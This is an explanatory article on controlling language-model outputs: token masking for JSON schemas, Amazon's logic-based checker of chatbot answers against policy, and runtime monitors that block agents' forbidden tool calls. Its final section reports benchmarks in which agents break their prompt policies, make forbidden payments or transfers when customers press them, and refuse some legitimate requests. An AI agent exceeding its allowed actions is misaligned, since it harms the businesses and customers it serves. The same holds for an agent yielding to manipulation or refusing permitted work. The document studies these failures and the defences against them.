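3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The decoder picks a token, the automaton moves to its new state, and the process repeats until the model produces the token that ends the text.

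Suppose the shop owes a customer 45 dollars. After `{"refund": `, the model assigns a probability of 50% to "45", 20% to "54", 20% to a quotation mark and 10% to the word "about". The mask removes the last two because they can't begin a number. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their 70% total raises "45" to 71% and "54" to 29%.

A simple automaton can't keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) instead describes compiling each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. The masking works the same way.

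A finished answer is valid for two reasons. Every permitted token leaves at least one way to complete the answer, so the model can't write itself into a dead end. The software also permits the end token only when the text already satisfies the schema. There are three main exceptions:

- The answer can reach the length limit before it is complete. A text field with no maximum length lets the model keep writing until this happens.
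- The model can refuse the request. OpenAI's service returns refusals in a separate field so that a program can detect them.
- The software may not support every feature of the schema. It then either rejects the schema or, worse, accepts it and leaves that feature unenforced.

### OpenAI's launch and later measurements

Open-source tools already masked tokens for models that people ran themselves. Masking needs the probability of every token, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that services such as OpenAI's did not supply these probabilities. Their customers had to wait for the provider to add masking. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode usually produced valid JSON, but Willison notes that this was not guaranteed.

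OpenAI launched Structured Outputs on 6 August 2024. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 scored below 40%. A newer model, GPT-4o, trained to understand schemas, scored 93%, and masking raised its score to 100%. However, the service accepted only part of the JSON Schema language, so the perfect score did not cover every schema a customer might want to use.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured how much this matters. They collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real software and counted how many led to a valid answer:

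| Tool | Function calls | Schemas with 30–100 fields | Schemas with 100–500 fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No masking | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI's figures are low because its service rejected most of the larger schemas. When it accepted a schema, the answer was valid at least 92% of the time in these three groups. The open-source tools accepted far more schemas but failed on more of those they accepted, often because they ran out of time. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI used its own model and the other rows used a small model with one billion parameters. Geng and colleagues also published the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose tool did best.

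The second test used an official collection of valid and invalid examples, sorted into 45 categories by schema feature. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in 3 categories but let through at least one invalid answer in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and let through an invalid answer in one. Guidance's behaviour is much safer for a refund system, because a developer notices a rejected schema immediately but might never notice an unenforced limit.

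Masking can slow a model down or speed it up. The test model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without masking, 27 to 30 with llama.cpp, and 30 to 47 with Outlines, which also took several seconds to compile each schema. With Guidance, it took only 6 to 10, because Guidance can skip steps where the schema already determines the text, such as a field name.

These measurements are from early 2025, and the tools have changed since, but large schemas still cause trouble. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from documents. For company financial reports, which used a 369-field schema, none of the answers was valid. Different tools can also interpret the same schema differently. For example, *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that JSON Schema does not define where whitespace goes,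 and that most models are sensitive to it.

### How masking can reverse a decision

Masking checks whether an answer can still be completed within the schema, but doesn't account for how likely the model was to complete it that way. Suppose the shop's LLM must now write APPROVE or DENY followed by a reason code, and the schema permits only one code for each decision. The model gives DENY a probability of 0.8 and APPROVE 0.2. After DENY, it gives the permitted code, "late request", only 0.05, because it puts most of the probability on a code that isn't in the schema. After APPROVE, it gives the permitted code, "faulty item", 0.9.

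| Answer | Model's own probability | With masking | Share of valid answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DENY, late request | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 80% | 18% |
| APPROVE, faulty item | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 20% | 82% |

The other 78% of the model's probability is on invalid answers. If the shop sampled without a mask and discarded the invalid answers, 0.18 ÷ 0.22 = 82% of the remaining answers would be approvals. With masking, both decisions are permitted at the first step, so the model still outputs DENY 80% of the time. After DENY, only one code is permitted, so its probability rises from 5% to 100%. Most customers would be refused for a reason to which the model had given a low probability.

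*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker example with 17 valid strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely under the model. Only 00000 starts with a zero, and masking produces it half the time instead of one time in 17.

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, aim to sample valid answers in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. This requires multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid answer. That chance is 0.05 after DENY and 0.9 after APPROVE, so the corrected weights are 0.04 and 0.18, which again gives 82% for APPROVE. In a real system, this would require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible continuations. They describe the exact calculation as intractable in general.

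The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, which draws complete answers until one is valid. It gives exactly the right proportions and would take about 4.5 attempts on average here. But if only one answer in a million were valid, it would take a million attempts on average.

Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, uses earlier draws to correct later ones. It starts by treating every permitted token as certain to lead to a valid answer, so its first draw is ordinary masking. If that draw is DENY, ASAp then calculates that 95% of the probability after DENY leads to invalid text, and reduces the weight of DENY from 0.8 to 0.04. On the next draw, APPROVE has a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.24 = 83%. Once the method has also tried APPROVE, the figure settles at 82%. In tests on code and other structured text, ASAp often produced answers that had a higher probability under the model than those from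 ordinary masking. But a shop that draws only one answer per customer would not benefit, because the first draw is uncorrected and the next customer's request is different.

Other methods balance accuracy and computing resources differently. *TreeCoder* (2025) compares ASAp with two of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises an answer and can work quickly on structured tasks. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial answers in parallel, which suits graphics processors but takes more memory. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) focuses on how far to go back after an invalid token. Masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the start, while the paper's own method usually goes back to a recent point where the model had low confidence. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards good complete answers, which shifts the computation into training.

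The corrected result may not be what the shop should want. The model assigned 76% probability to denying the refund for a reason missing from the schema. Masking keeps the denial but gives a false reason, while grammar-aligned decoding mostly approves a refund that the model would usually have denied. If the missing reason was good, both results are bad. The shop would do better to add a code for "other reason" and have a person read those cases.

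### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Developers also worry that a model forced to write JSON reasons less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models and found large drops in performance on reasoning tasks. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of school maths problems when it answered in ordinary text, but 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields. A fixed format sometimes helped on classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses.

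Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. In a task that asked models to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. A schema can set this order. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, it scored 86% on the letters task, compared with 83% in ordinary text, and 92% on the maths problems, compared with 95% in ordinary text.

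In November 2024, Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the study had compared different prompts. One of the prompts for JSON mode told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts:

| Task | Without masking | With masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

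Kurt works for .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding. The letters test had only 150 questions, so a gap of four percentage points is about six answers. His results are good evidence that the original losses were exaggerated, but weak evidence that masking helps. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the rebuttal compelling but still concluded that fixed formats can hurt performance.

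Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *The Format Tax*, which separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, first with ordinary text, then with a prompt that requested a format, and finally with the same prompt and the mask switched on. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Tam and colleagues' figure of 49% fits this pattern, because no mask was active in that test either. Two of the three researchers had also worked on grammar-aligned decoding, and their result implies that correcting the distortion would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

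Letting the model answer in ordinary text and convert the answer to the format in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. But when a mask enforced the XML format, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, solved only 29.5% of the maths problems, and in some answers it filled the answer field with a phrase about proceeding to solve the problem. Its previous version scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training had concentrated on JSON.

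Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a short proof that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and assume that the schema permits the right answer. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step of the right answer, then

probability with masking = probability without masking ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

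Each Z is at most 1, so masking can't lower the probability of the right answer. The refund example is consistent with this. If the right answer is to approve because the item is faulty, masking raises its probability from 18% to 20%, but it also raises the probability of the wrong valid answer from 4% to 80%. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, and it doesn't cover a mask that restricts the reasoning itself. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy usually improved, but one model lost 6.6 points on competition maths.

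For most uses, the order of the fields and the wording of the prompt probably matter more than the mask. Letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final decision avoids most of the known problems.

### What a valid refund field guarantees

A tighter schema can rule out some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones. Nguyen and colleagues required exactly four letters in the task with four names, and a whole number from 0 to 999 in a maths competition where every answer lies in that range. These limits improved accuracy by up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than the format alone. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) similarly found that masking with a task's full schema beat masking with the general rules of JSON, which beat no masking.

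The shop's limit of 200 dollars is a hard constraint, so as long as the software enforces it correctly, no completed answer can contain a refund of 350. But the mask only blocks forbidden continuations, whereas a projection layer would replace a forbidden number with the nearest permitted one. If the model writes one digit at a time and would otherwise write 350, it can write 3 and then 5, since 35 is within the limit. The mask then blocks the 0, and the shop may end up with a refund of 35. Geng and colleagues describe a similar risk in a field that doesn't allow commas. A model that would otherwise write "89,000" might write 890000 once the mask blocks the comma.

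The customer owed 45 dollars could also receive 54, which is a whole number within the range. OpenAI warned at launch that its service does not prevent mistakes in the values, and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of the values separately from compliance with the schema. The shop could prevent refunds above the price the customer paid by setting that price as the upper limit for each request. The right amount may still depend on whether the item was faulty and what the refund policy allows, so the shop needs to check separately that the amount is right.

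Masking can make errors harder to notice. Without it, a model might write "about 45, but please check the receipt". The shop's program would fail to read this and could pass it to an employee. With the mask, the model has to produce a number, and the program pays it out. A schema can also permit the value "unsure", but nothing forces the model to use it when it should.

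## Checking a language model's answers against a written policy

A mask can keep a refund between 0 and 200 dollars, but it can't check whether the company's policy allows a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

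Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within the 90 days, and was still trying to get the money back the following February. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

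Air Canada never disclosed how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been an LLM. But LLMs also misstate rules, and a company that is responsible for what they say has good reason to check each answer before a customer sees it.

### How Amazon's checker works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. Its designers describe it in a paper (An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*). It works in five steps:

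1. An LLM reads the policy one passage at a time and turns it into variables, each with a description in English, and logical rules that connect them.
2. People review the rules and correct them. This step is optional.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three LLMs separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion, using the policy's variables.
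4. An SMT solver compares the three translations. By default, the service continues only if all three agree in meaning.
5. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

In the last step, the solver searches for a counterexample, here a situation that fits the rules and the premises but makes the conclusion false. It also searches for a situation that makes the conclusion true. The examples below are invented, for a park where visitors over 65 qualify for a senior discount:

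| Verdict | Conclusion in the situations that fit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | True in all of them | "I'm 70. Do I qualify for the senior discount?" "Yes." |
| Invalid | False in all of them | "I'm 70. Do I qualify for the senior discount?" "No." |
| Satisfiable | True in some, false in others | "Do I qualify for the senior discount?" "Yes." |
| Impossible | No situation fits | "I'm 70 and not over 65. Do I qualify?" "No." |

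The service has three more verdicts for text that never reaches this test because its translations disagree, it doesn't fit the policy's variables, or it is too long. Only "valid" counts as approval.

The software helps reviewers with the second step by flagging unused variables and contradictory rules. It also uses fixed templates to show each rule in plain English, so no LLM can introduce a mistake at that point. The solver can also generate test cases from the rules. If a reviewer disagrees with a test's result, at least one rule must be wrong.

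### The senior with 35.40 dollars

The paper's main example is a park with a complicated price list. Admission costs 50 dollars, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone with a discount pays a 10-dollar processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the final fee in credits, which are worth a dollar each and cost 60 cents in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

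A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough.

| Step | Without credits | With 15 credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-season price | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| After the discount | 22.50 | 28.125 |
| With the processing fee | 32.50 | 38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | 0 | 9.00 |
| Rest of the fee, in cash | 32.50 | 23.125 |
| Total before tax | 32.50 | 32.125 |
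| Total with tax | 35.75 | 35.34 |

She can get in with six cents to spare. An and colleagues gave the policy, question and answer to two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both judged the chatbot's answer correct. Both calculated 35.75 and dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount, but neither worked out the total. The solver found the option of buying 15 credits and returned "satisfiable", with one situation in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't.

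"Satisfiable" is a mild verdict here. She asked whether she could visit, and she can, so most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong. The service treats the number of credits as unknown, so the answer is true if she buys none and false if she buys 15. Its logic cannot express "there is some purchase that works", because the designers considered such statements rarely necessary in policies written for people and left them out. The verdict does little harm in practice, since the service still withholds approval and the two situations show the chatbot what it overlooked.

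The result also depends on how the LLM translated the tax rule, because the solver calculates correctly from whichever reading it is given. The LLM applied the 10% to what the visitor actually spends. If "final expense" meant the whole fee of 38.125, the same 15 credits would bring her total to 35.94, over her budget.

### What the 99.4% measures

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents. Many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. They created faulty answers by dropping conditions, reversing the conclusion or merging contradictory answers. This gave them 377 correct answers and 186 that were wrong, incomplete or impossible to settle from the document. The service checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions in total. Nobody had reviewed the rules in this test.

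| | Approved | Not approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Faulty answers | 10 | 548 |

The headline result is a "soundness" of 99.4%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. The paper instead calculates soundness as 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689, where 10 is the number of false approvals and 1,689 is the number of all decisions, including the 1,510 in which the service approved nothing. A checker that rejected everything would therefore score 100%. The designers acknowledge this and so also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was only 14.9%.

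They chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a false approval. A person who acts on an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals are false, which was 10 of 179, or 5.6%.

That 5.6% comes from a test in which a third of the answers were faulty, so it would change with the quality of the chatbot. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the service made errors at the same rates, only about 0.6% of its approvals would be false. The false positive rate, the share of faulty answers that the service approves, doesn't depend on this mix, and was 1.8% (10 of 558) in the test. It may not stay that low in practice, because answers altered by a fixed recipe may not resemble the mistakes that LLMs make.

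The researchers ran other checkers on the same answers:

| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | False share of approvals | Soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
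| LLM judge, three unanimous votes | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| LLM judge, one vote after long reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 10.8% | 93.0% |

An LLM judge reads the policy and the answer and gives a verdict without using a solver. LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several answers from an LLM.

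An and colleagues set a threshold of 99% soundness, which only LINC and Amazon's service met. The threshold favours checkers that rarely approve anything. Randomly discarding two-thirds of the approvals from the LLM judge with long reasoning would leave, on average, about 207 correct and 16 false ones, for a soundness of 99.0%. The judge would then meet the threshold and still approve more correct answers than Amazon's service, although its remaining approvals would be no more likely to be correct than before.

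The service's approvals were false 5.6% of the time, slightly less often than the LLM judges' (7.3% and 7.6%). With only 10 false approvals and three runs of every question, that gap could easily be chance. The stronger argument for the logical approach is that people can inspect and correct the rules, which this test didn't allow.

AWS had advertised the service in stronger terms in its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which cites "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Most readers would take this to mean that the service recognises up to 99% of correct answers. In the designers' own test, it recognised 14.9% of them, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. Only soundness was close to 99%. The notice doesn't define accuracy or describe a test, so the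 claim may rest on other data, but a buyer shouldn't expect the service to approve nearly every correct answer.

### What review and revision add

The designers also tested the service on Ryanair's refund policy, using 44 correct and 18 faulty statements. Before people reviewed the rules, the service approved 11 of the correct statements and 2 of the faulty ones. After several hours of human review, it approved 20 of the correct statements and none of the faulty ones.

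This is a large improvement, but the reviewers had used some of the same tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third were new to them. The sample is also small. Even if all 62 tests had been new, 20 approvals without an error would be compatible with an actual false approval rate as high as 14%.

An operator can also send a rejected answer back to the LLM with the solver's explanation and ask for a revision. For the senior visitor, "35.40 is not enough unless you buy credits" would fit the policy much better. An and colleagues tested this on human-reviewed policies from six businesses. The share of answers the service approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

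However, the service also determined which revisions passed, so an LLM that keeps revising may eventually pass by mistake, as a bad model can after repeated safety tests on the same data. On the ConditionalQA questions, approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. The researchers then had an LLM judge with three votes assess the final answers, and their figures imply that it disagreed with about 43% of the approvals. LLM judges make plenty of mistakes too, so the true error rate could be much lower. For 14 questions that the documents didn't answer, the service ended up approving an answer to only one, compared with nine when the LLM judge acted as the checker.

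### Errors in translation

The solver's calculation is about as reliable as ordinary software gets, so the false approvals almost certainly come from LLM errors in translating the policy or the answer, apart from any caused by mislabelled test answers.

Ryanair's policy, for example, states early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The LLM turned both passages into rules without connecting them. A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated was therefore both entitled and not entitled to a refund, and the solver returned "impossible". (Catala, the programming language for statutes, keeps exceptions separate to avoid this kind of problem.) The contradiction at least made the error visible. If the LLM had left out the exception, the service would have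 rejected correct answers about denied boarding without any sign that the rule was at fault.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund when a departure is at least five hours late, but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim. Only the airline can decide what it meant, but three LLMs may well agree on one reading, and the service would then assign that reading full confidence.

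Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested how well five LLMs translate contracts into logic. They paired clauses from real confidentiality agreements with statements. The LLMs translated each pair, and the solver Z3 then determined whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open. Z3's verdicts were right 74.5% of the time with translations from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five, and between 42.1% and 60.3% of the time with the others. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time.

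Some translations contained invented rules. One clause only required a party to return materials on request, but the LLM added permissions and obligations that would survive the end of the contract. Other translations left out assumptions that any lawyer would make. For example, one clause restricts the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. A lawyer would probably conclude that the recipient may use the information only for the purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled the data by strict logic, they moved 71 statements from "implied" to "left open". Two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels. A strict checker will therefore withhold approval from many answers that people would accept, which probably explains part of the low recall of Amazon's service.

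Wang and colleagues also asked the LLMs to reach a verdict themselves, in place of the solver. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the LLM reported that a statement was implied or contradicted when the real solver, given the same logic, found that the clause left it open. Amazon's service avoids this problem by running a real solver, but a company that only prompts an LLM to "check this formally" does not.

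### Ways to catch a bad translation

One way to test a translation is to translate it back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had an LLM translate each of 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Before any repair, they were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the LLM and the legal code. When an LLM identified the step that had gone wrong and redid it, the share rose to between 79% and 95%.

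A translation can match and still be wrong. If the first step drops a condition, both the English version and the second logical version will lack it too. A mismatch doesn't prove that the first step was wrong, either. One of the researchers read 25 of the translations without seeing the solver's verdict, and found a minor error in 1 of the 14 that had matched and 3 of the 11 that hadn't. The sample is too small to show how reliably a match indicates a correct translation. The rules that repair failed to fix often contained exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depend on something else, all of which are common in refund and benefit rules.

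Amazon's comparison of three translations can miss errors in a similar way, since the LLMs can share a misreading. The comparison also covers only the chatbot's answers. The policy's rules are translated only once, so their accuracy depends mainly on the human review.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks an LLM's translation of a sentence into logic without relying on a second LLM. It uses a large grammar of English, written by linguists, to work out every reading of the sentence that the grammar allows. "Every student read a book" has at least two, because the students may or may not have read the same book. A solver then checks whether the LLM's translation is equivalent to one of the readings. The program gives no verdict when it can't analyse the sentence fully. The verdicts it did give were almost always correct, but it was tested mostly on simple sentences from standard logic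 tests, and the grammar may well be unable to analyse a long legal clause. The program also accepts a translation that matches any of the readings, even if the policy's author intended a different one.

The choice of variables also affects what can be checked. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that one sentence can have several correct translations into logic that carry different amounts of information. "Every student passed some exam" could use a single property, "passed some exam", or separate variables for the student, the exam and the grade. The first version is correct, but no checker could use it to answer a question about a particular exam. Likewise, if an airline's rules have no variable for denied boarding, the service can't translate an answer about it.

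Brunello and colleagues also warn that wrong formulas can produce the right verdict, which limits what reviewers can learn from test cases. If an LLM had translated "greater than 65" as "65 or older", tests with visitors aged 40 and 70 would pass, and only a test with a 65-year-old would reveal the mistake.

### What an auditor can recheck

When the service returns "valid", "invalid" or "impossible", it also provides the translated question and answer and the policy rules behind the verdict. An auditor can run these records through a different solver and should get the same result. If an LLM judge approved the answer instead, the auditor would have only a written explanation, which can be plausible but wrong, as the two Claude models' accounts of the park prices were.

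The auditor can also compare each rule with the passage it came from. A mistake found this way could be corrected for many customers at once, because someone could rerun every saved case that used the faulty rule. The Australian government was able to resolve Robodebt's debts in bulk for much the same reason.

Reading the rules takes time, however. In one test, the service turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. The auditor also can't tell from the saved logic whether the customer told the truth or whether the LLM left out something she wrote, and has to go back to the conversation for that. The LLMs may translate differently if someone runs them again, so the operator needs to keep the original translations.

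### Letting the rules decide

In Amazon's design, an LLM writes the answer and the rules check it. In some other systems, statistical models supply the facts and written rules determine the decision. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for cancer of the lining of the womb, where doctors assign each patient to one of four risk groups. Medical guidelines sometimes give one finding priority over all others. For example, a tumour with a mutation in the POLE gene belongs in the low-risk group even if it looks aggressive under the microscope. Because the mutation is rare, a model trained for average accuracy can learn to rely on the tumour's appearance and misclassify these patients.

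Dai and colleagues write their design as

decision = G(P(x), R)

Here x is the patient's data, P extracts the facts, R is the set of guideline rules, and G applies them. P consists of three separate programs, for microscope images, molecular data and clinical records. Each produces a report in a fixed format without access to the others' reports. G then searches for a rule that settles the case. If it finds one, such as the POLE rule, that rule alone determines the risk group. Otherwise an LLM chooses a risk group based on relevant passages from the guidelines. A final check blocks any result that conflicts with an active rule.

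On 541 patients, the system chose the right group 94.3% of the time. When an overriding rule applied, 0.93% of the results broke it. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in extracting molecular facts. For example, if the molecular program misses a POLE mutation, the system does not apply the overriding rule. Replacing the LLM did not change how well the system followed the overriding rules.

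The researchers then ran the system unchanged on 95 patients from another collection. It was right 84.2% of the time, while ordinary neural networks from the first collection scored below 31%. The correct answers in this test came from the guidelines, which strongly favors a system that applies them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the result is evidence that the system keeps following the rules on new data, but not that its risk groups predict patients' outcomes.

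An airline could handle bereavement fares in the same way. An LLM would read the customer's message and fill in a few fields, such as the date of travel and the relationship to the person who died. Ordinary code would apply the policy, and a fixed template would state the result. If the code matched the policy, such a system couldn't have offered Moffatt a reduction after travel. The LLM could still get the date of travel wrong, so it would make sense to ask customers to confirm the extracted facts.

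When a decision depends on a few known facts, this arrangement seems better than checking an LLM's answer afterwards. It gives every customer a decision, while Amazon's checker approved fewer than half of the correct answers even after people had reviewed the rules. A checker is more useful for open-ended questions about a long policy, where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. Letting the rules decide also requires someone to first turn each guideline into rules by hand.

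Dai and colleagues' guarantee covers only the cases that a fixed rule settles. In the others, the LLM's choice is still a prediction, even though the LLM is given the guidelines. An operator who uses this design should therefore record how often no rule applies, because if none applies to most customers, the LLM is making most of the decisions.

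## Blocking forbidden actions by language-model agents

An agent is an LLM connected to tools, which are programs that look up orders, cancel flights or pay out money. The LLM decides which tool to call and with what values. A customer can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but an agent acts on its own output. Suppose the shop that capped refunds at 200 dollars now lets its LLM issue refunds.

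The shop could write the limit into the agent's prompt, which makes a large refund less likely but is only a soft constraint. Or it could put a runtime monitor between the agent and the payment system:

1. The agent proposes a call, for example a refund of 350 dollars on order 7731.
2. The monitor, an ordinary program, reads the tool's name and the amount.
3. If the amount is 200 or less, the monitor passes the call on. Otherwise it blocks the call and returns an error message to the agent.
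4. The payment system accepts calls only from the monitor, so the agent has no other way to pay.

A persuasive customer can change what the agent proposes, but not the monitor's comparison with 200.

### How often agents break the rules in their prompts

A common test is *τ-bench* (2024), in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop, using working databases and a written policy. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. The test's successor, *τ²-bench*, adds a telecoms company.

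*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 on the τ²-bench tasks that call for a refusal. The model handled 86.5% of the airline tasks and 72.1% of the telecoms tasks correctly. Each task ran four times, and the model got only 75.0% of the airline tasks and 44.2% of the telecoms tasks right every time.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) counted the tasks in which four models broke no rule, whether or not they completed the task. The policy in their prompts was the models' only restraint. The last column covers long computer tasks, such as editing documents.

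| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Shop (114 tasks) | Computer work (43 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 86% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 90% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 89% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 88% | 56% |

The researchers set the models to reason only briefly where they had that option, so longer reasoning might improve these figures.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with customer requests meant to make them misuse a tool they are allowed to use, for instance by transferring more than the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in over 98% of these cases without seeing the policy, and in 13% to 15% with the policy in its prompt. It also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Even with the policy in the prompt, if each attempt had a 14% chance of success, independently of the others, someone who tried five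 times would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

Small models do much worse. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a model with 26 billion parameters on τ²-bench. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of the tool calls that changed something broke the policy, or 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the customer-confirmation rule. In the shop tasks, the figure was 30.8%.

An agent may also have to find the right policy. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), it must search for the policy among the 698 documents of a fictional bank. Agents completed at most 25.52% of the tasks, or 39.69% when they were given the right documents, according to *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026). The models tested date from late 2025. The scores measure task completion, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean many policy violations.

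Some operators have another LLM check each call. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to do this. It let a forbidden call through in about 8% of the hostile cases and blocked a call in 6% to 7% of the legitimate ones. Such a guard makes sense for rules that exist only as prose. The researchers note that operators can use exact checks directly where they have them. One of their sample rules, a 500-dollar limit on transfers, needs only a comparison.

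### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can achieve if it watches one run of a program step by step and can stop the program before any step. The monitor can't see the future or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite point and can't be put right afterwards. More exactly:

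if a run σ is forbidden, there is a number i such that every run beginning with the first i steps of σ is forbidden too

The rule "no refund before the agent has looked up the order" is a safety property. The monitor needs two states, "not looked up" and "looked up". It switches to "looked up" when the agent looks up the order, and it blocks any refund call made before then.

A monitor that works by stopping the agent can't enforce the rule "every approved customer eventually gets paid", because the rule isn't a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the money could still arrive later, so the rule is never definitely broken. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer got nothing. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

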